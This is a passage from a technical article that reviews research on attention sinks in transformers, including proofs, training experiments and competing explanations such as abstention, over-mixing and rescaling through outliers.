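In vision transformers, a gate removed the sinks with short value vectors but seemed to create many more with value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues trained two large vision transformers for 50 epochs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of the two had Qiu and colleagues' gate for each head and coordinate. They counted sinks on 1,984 other images, using the thresholds for NOP-like and broadcast-like sinks described earlier.

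| Sinks per image | NOP-like | Broadcast-like |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 |

The counts cover 368 heads in 23 layers, so 3.80 sinks per image means only about one head in a hundred formed one. Fesser and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The rise in broadcast-like sinks is large and also appears under a stricter counting rule. When every query, rather than 90% of queries, had to give the sink at least half its attention, the count still rose from 0.02 to 1.56. The fall in NOP-like sinks is much less certain, because the model without a gate had only 0.02 under the stricter rule.

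Fesser and colleagues conclude that once heads can suppress their output directly, the model shifts shared communication towards broadcast-like sinks. But their rule classifies a sink by its attention weights and the length of its value, and doesn't account for the gate. In a gated model, a head could give 0.9 of its attention to a token with a value of ordinary length, then multiply the result by 0.02. The sink would count as broadcast-like even though the head wrote almost nothing. This is plausible given Wang's results, in which values kept their ordinary length when something else suppressed the token's contribution. Repeating the count using each head's output after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 sinks add anything to the residual stream.

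In a further experiment, Fesser and colleagues gave the model a separate pathway for shared information, which averages all tokens with learned weights and adds the result to each of them. They also penalised attention for adding the same vector to every token. With the gate and this pathway together, broadcast-like sinks fell from 3.80 to 0.53 per image. This drop would be expected if the sinks had been carrying shared information and the pathway took over, but the experiment does not settle the question. The penalty applied to the attention output before the gate, so it would also discourage a sink with a long value vector that the gate was already silencing.

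## Whether heads park because they need to abstain

When a model has a gate that can silence its heads, attention to the first token mostly disappears. This fits the usual explanation of parking, that a head sometimes needs to write nothing. The explanation rests on five premises:

1. Some heads improve the model's predictions only at some tokens.
2. At all other tokens, such a head should add nothing to the residual stream.
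3. The head's attention weights must sum to one.
4. The values of ordinary tokens cannot all be close to zero, because the head needs them when it reads.
5. Those values will not reliably cancel, because they change with the text.

If all five hold, wherever the head should add nothing, it has to put nearly all its attention weight on a token whose value carries no content. The argument does not determine which token this is, but the first token is a good candidate because the causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens.

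The apostrophe head and the code head described earlier support the first premise. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves the rest of the argument for one artificial task.

### A task that requires a sink

Each sequence in this task starts with BOS, and one later token, at a random position $j$, is the trigger. Three coordinates of each vector mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. Counting BOS as position 1, the head has to output

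$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

at the trigger, which is the average of all tokens so far except BOS. Everywhere else it has to output the zero vector. The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible sequence.

The theorem concerns a layer with a single softmax head. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss $\eta$ below which the head must give BOS a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at every non-trigger position in all but a fraction $\delta$ of sequences.

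To see why, let $v(z)$ be the value of token $z$ after multiplication by $W_O$. At BOS the head can attend only to BOS, and its output must be within $\eta$ of zero, so $v(\mathrm{BOS})$ has length at most $\eta$. If the second token is an ordinary token $z$, the output there is a mixture of $v(\mathrm{BOS})$ and $v(z)$, which must also be within $\eta$ of zero. The weight on $z$ times the length of $v(z)$ is therefore at most $2\eta$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.001 and the head gives $z$ a weight of 0.1, then $v(z)$ has length at most 0.02. Similar bounds hold later in the sequence, because adding tokens can only lower the softmax weight of those already there.

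A head that does not park therefore has to shrink the values of the tokens it attends to, which causes an error at the trigger. If the head failed to park in more than a negligible share of sequences, the shrunken tokens would include two that differ in a single content coordinate, say by 1. If each is placed between BOS and the same trigger token, the correct averages differ by 0.5. The values of BOS and the middle token are almost zero, so the head can only change the weight on the trigger's value, which moves the output along one fixed line. Since the task has at least two content coordinates, we can choose one that does not lie along this line. The head then cannot reproduce the difference and gets at least one of the two sequences wrong, which contradicts the low loss.

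At positions after the trigger, the head also has to put little weight on the trigger token, whose value vector must be long. Ran-Milo shows that this weight can be at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$, or about 4% when $\eta$ is 0.01.

The task requires the output at BOS itself to be zero, which makes the sink's value short from the outset. This requirement simplifies the proof, but the head would have to park at the second token even without it. Otherwise, $v(\mathrm{BOS})$ would have to cancel $v(z)$ for many different tokens $z$, so all their values would lie along one line, leaving too few directions to reproduce the content at the trigger. Without the requirement, the sink's short value would be a consequence of parking.

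### ReLU attention and deeper models

Ran-Milo also constructed a head that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let $t_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $o_k$ be 1 if token $k$ is ordinary. The weights are

$$A_{ik} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t_i\,(t_k + o_k)\big)}{i-1}.$$

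At a non-trigger token, $t_i$ is zero and so is every weight. At the trigger, every token except BOS gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which gives the required average.

According to Ran-Milo, the necessity proof extends beyond softmax to any attention whose total weight stays above some fixed positive number and in which adding a key never raises the weight of another. It does not apply to a head with a learned sink score, because the total weight on that head's real tokens can fall to zero. Gated models keep normalised weights and still mostly lose their sinks, so normalisation forces a head to park only if the head has no other way to silence its output. This qualifies Ran-Milo's description of normalisation as the fundamental driver of sinks.

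The result for several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at one or more non-trigger positions after BOS. It covers only stacks of single-head attention layers, without a residual stream or MLPs.

Depth weakens the guarantee further. In the proof, if the second token puts at least $\epsilon$ of its attention on itself in each of $D$ layers, at least $\epsilon^D$ of the final output at that position still comes from that token. This leads to a contradiction only if the loss is small compared with $\epsilon^D$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\epsilon^D$ is $10^{-4}$ with four layers and $10^{-32}$ with 32 layers, which is far below any loss that training could reach.

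Ran-Milo's experiments go beyond the cases the theorems cover. A single softmax head trained on sequences of 16 tokens gave BOS nearly all its attention at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation over 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU head reached similar accuracy with almost no attention to BOS. In a model with two layers of two heads each, all four softmax heads formed strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads each, every layer had at least one strong sink, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. The ReLU versions of both models had no sinks.

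### How far the premises hold outside the task

The theorem applies only to a nearly perfect head, and its proof gives no usable value for $\eta$. The theorem's loss is the single worst error, whereas language models train on average loss, which a slight or occasional leak raises only a little. Most heads in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B rarely parked fully, so they are far from the limit that the theorem describes.

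The default output can also be a fixed nonzero vector $b$. Because the attention weights sum to one, subtracting $b$ from every value subtracts $b$ from the output. The problem is then the same as before with shifted values, so the head still has to park, but on a token whose value is close to $b$. Later layers can compensate for a constant, so we can relax the second premise to require only that the head add nothing that varies with the text. The relaxed premise still explains the concentrated attention, but not why sink values so often have small norms.

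Two heads can also cancel each other, because the model uses the sum of all heads' outputs. Suppose two heads in the same layer attend to the same ordinary tokens with the same weights, and one head's values are the negatives of the other's. Their outputs cancel whatever the text contains. At the trigger, one head averages the tokens while the other attends to BOS, so only the average remains. This solves Ran-Milo's task without either head parking at a non-trigger token. The trained multi-head models still have strong sinks, which suggests that training favours parking even when the task doesn't require it.

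In the trigger task, ordinary values must stay long because the same tokens matter at one query and not at others. This premise can fail for a head that reads only one kind of token. The apostrophe head could in principle have near-zero values for everything except apostrophes. When it had nothing to read, it could then attend to any mixture of other tokens and would not need BOS. Ran-Milo expects a similar proof to work for heads that retrieve one marked token, as the apostrophe head does, but leaves it to future work.

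Where the theorem applies, it shows that a head that has to switch between reading and abstaining must park. But a head that attends to BOS may be doing something else, such as broadcasting a vector that later layers use. Other explanations of sinks therefore remain open, and some are more compatible with abstention than their papers' titles suggest.

### Preventing over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues attribute sinks to a problem affecting the whole network. Only attention moves information between tokens, and it does so by averaging. Over many layers and a long text, repeated averaging can make the tokens' representations so similar that the model can hardly distinguish them. Attention to BOS slows this because BOS contains nothing from the text.

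They support the idea with a bound on how strongly a small change in one token can affect another. Let $\bar A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, plus one if $i=j$ to account for the residual stream. Then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar A^{(L)}_{i k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar A^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1 j},$$

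where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ depends on their weight matrices. The sum runs over every route by which information can travel from $j$ to $i$. No route from a later token passes through BOS, because BOS sees only itself, so any weight on BOS drops out of the sum.

Suppose each layer has one head that always gives BOS a weight of $a$. For a given token $i$, the products for all routes from all ordinary tokens then add up to $(2-a)^L$. With 32 layers, this is about 4.3 billion for $a=0$ but only 21 for $a=0.9$. These figures concern an upper limit, and lowering that limit does not prove that the actual effect is smaller. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them.

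Barbero and colleagues measured mixing directly by changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and comparing Gemma 7B's representations before and after. The change spread much further through the model when they removed BOS. This would happen whatever the reason heads park on BOS, because without it they write a mixture of the other tokens' values. The experiment shows that sinks limit mixing, but not that heads learned to park for that reason.

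The effect of context length during training is better evidence for over-mixing. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied the context length. Sinks hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. Abstention alone does not obviously predict this. The average of a few value vectors usually has a larger norm than the average of many, so a head with nothing to read should do more harm in a short context.

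The missing sinks may have another cause. When training contexts are short, first tokens make up a larger share of the training data, and the model has to predict the next token from each of them. Turning the first position into an empty slot may therefore increase the training loss more.

Another set of runs counts against the idea that the model needs a strong sink at the first token. Barbero and colleagues varied how they packed documents into training sequences and whether they used BOS. Excluding models trained with BOS always first and then tested without it, the sink rate ranged from 28% to 91%, while the validation loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. The sink rate counts only sinks at the first token, so sinks at other positions may have compensated.

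In both the over-mixing and abstention accounts, a parked head writes little, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way to build approximate no-ops. Under abstention, writing little helps because the head has nothing useful to add at that token, whereas under over-mixing it helps because the network has to exchange less information overall, even if the head's contribution would be harmless by itself.

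Over-mixing across many layers cannot be the only cause of parking, because Ran-Milo's single-layer model parked on sequences of 16 tokens. It also does not explain why the sink in Rizwan and colleagues' small model almost vanished when they scored only its final answer. Depth and text length stayed the same, but much of what heads wrote at earlier tokens no longer affected the loss directly. One could separate the accounts in a large model by varying how much the other heads mix while keeping one head's useful contribution the same. Only the over-mixing account predicts that this would change how often that head parks.

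### Mutual reinforcement during training

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* explains how a sink grows by analysing a simplified version of its toy task. In this version, the MLP already predicts what follows an ordinary character, and the head's output goes straight into the scores for the next character. Anything the head adds after an ordinary character can therefore only make the prediction worse.

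Training therefore raises the sink's score, which takes weight away from the other tokens. As the sink gains weight, any harmful part of its value does more damage, so training shrinks that part. The smaller value makes it safer to give the sink even more weight.

The paper proves each half of this loop separately. If the sink value is a harmless constant, the sink's score after training time $t$ is

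$$z_s(t) = \tfrac12 \log t + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Each increase of 1 in the score thus takes about 7.4 times as much training as the last. If the score is fixed at a high level, training removes all of the sink value except the part that raises every character's score equally, which doesn't affect the prediction. With 64 characters, this shrinks a random starting value to about an eighth of its length.

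In the trained toy model, the losses on both parts of the task were close to their minimum after 1,000 steps, but the sink's score kept growing until about step 100,000. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, on one short prompt, the sink's scores also rose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while its values shrank. The paper lists logarithmic growth in OLMo as inconclusive.

The simplified model also has optimal solutions in which the sink's score is low. Leaving out the harmless constant, they satisfy

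$$v_s = -\frac{1-a}{a}\, r,$$

where $a$ is again the weight on the sink and $r$ is the average of the other values. The sink value exactly cancels what the other tokens add. This works only because the analysis assumes the same character counts at every position, which makes $r$ a fixed vector. In real text $r$ changes, and no single sink value can cancel it everywhere. The simplification thus removes the fifth premise, and the need to park disappears with it. The paper notes that models trained on the toy task end up with high sink scores anyway, and the variation in their training text is a likely reason.

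The mutual-reinforcement account therefore describes how training reaches a solution, but it assumes that the head should be silent at some tokens. With ReLU in place of softmax in the toy model, the sink's score did not grow and its value did not shrink. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent in a three-layer model removed the massive activations, but heads still parked on the sinks.

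The two accounts can differ on how strong a sink needs to be. Reinforcement may raise a sink's score past the point where raising it helps. One could test this by freezing the sink's score relative to the other tokens' scores once the loss has levelled off. If the final model is no worse, the later growth was unnecessary.

### Rescaling through outliers

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats sinks as one case of a more general effect, in which an extreme value, combined with normalisation, rescales everything else. In attention, this rescaling is the implicit gate $1-a$ described earlier.

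RMSNorm can have a similar effect in the residual stream. If 4,095 channels have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 1,000, RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary channels to 0.064 of their size.

Qiu and colleagues use the term "residual sinks" for channels that are unusually large at nearly every token. In one of their models, the learned scale after normalisation was close to 1 for most channels but as low as 0.004 for the residual sink. The large channel therefore rescales the others through normalisation but contributes little itself, much like an attention sink with a small value vector. Residual sinks also occur in gpt-oss, where a learned sink score has removed attention sinks from the real tokens, so a need for heads to abstain does not explain residual sinks.

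To test whether models need the outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. They either clipped large values in the residual stream or replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh. The table shows the final loss with and without a gate on each head's output.

| Change | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| Clip at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
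| Clip at 10 | training diverged | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh, at the best learning rate tried | 2.216 | 2.041 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that training becomes unstable mainly because clipping disrupts rescaling in attention. The results are equally consistent with heads needing to abstain. Clipping at 10 removes the massive activations that help distinguish the sink's key from other keys, so heads may lose the key they park on, and a gate gives them another way to abstain. They leave open why models need rescaling, and a need to abstain would be one explanation.

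Abstention is rescaling by a factor $1-a$ close to zero. If heads used sinks only to abstain, the factor would usually be close to zero or close to one. Oskin's census suggests that intermediate values are common, since much of the attention on sinks came from queries where the head was not abstaining.

A separate experiment could test whether the intermediate values matter by replacing the factor at each query with either zero or the value it typically takes when the head reads. If the loss hardly changed, describing abstention as on or off would be enough. A clear rise in loss would show that the model uses the intermediate values.

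### A geometric reference frame

An earlier paper, *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025), proposed another explanation. As Ran-Milo summarises it, sinks are learned "reference-frame anchors" in the space of representations, and their pattern depends strongly on how a model encodes position. The strongest form of this idea would be that a constant vector gives all tokens a common point of comparison, like the origin of a coordinate system. A model would then need a sink even if every head always had something useful to read.

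The dependence on positional encoding does not favour this account over abstention. If heads need a sink to abstain, training can produce one using whatever components the architecture has. Ran-Milo makes this point about the GPT-2 circuit described earlier, whose components are missing from other models that still have sinks.

Learned sink scores are harder to reconcile with the reference-frame explanation. Such a score is a single number per head. It can let the head abstain, but it has no direction in representation space and so cannot act as a point of comparison. Yet in Fu and colleagues' experiments, models with a learned sink score did slightly better than ordinary ones. Those models could still keep an anchor elsewhere in the residual stream.

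The reference-frame account would gain support if a model whose heads could already abstain still formed a constant vector at some position, and if changing that vector's direction with all attention weights held fixed made the model perform worse. DeepSeek-V4 would be a good model to test because its first token can still attract substantial attention despite the learned sink score.
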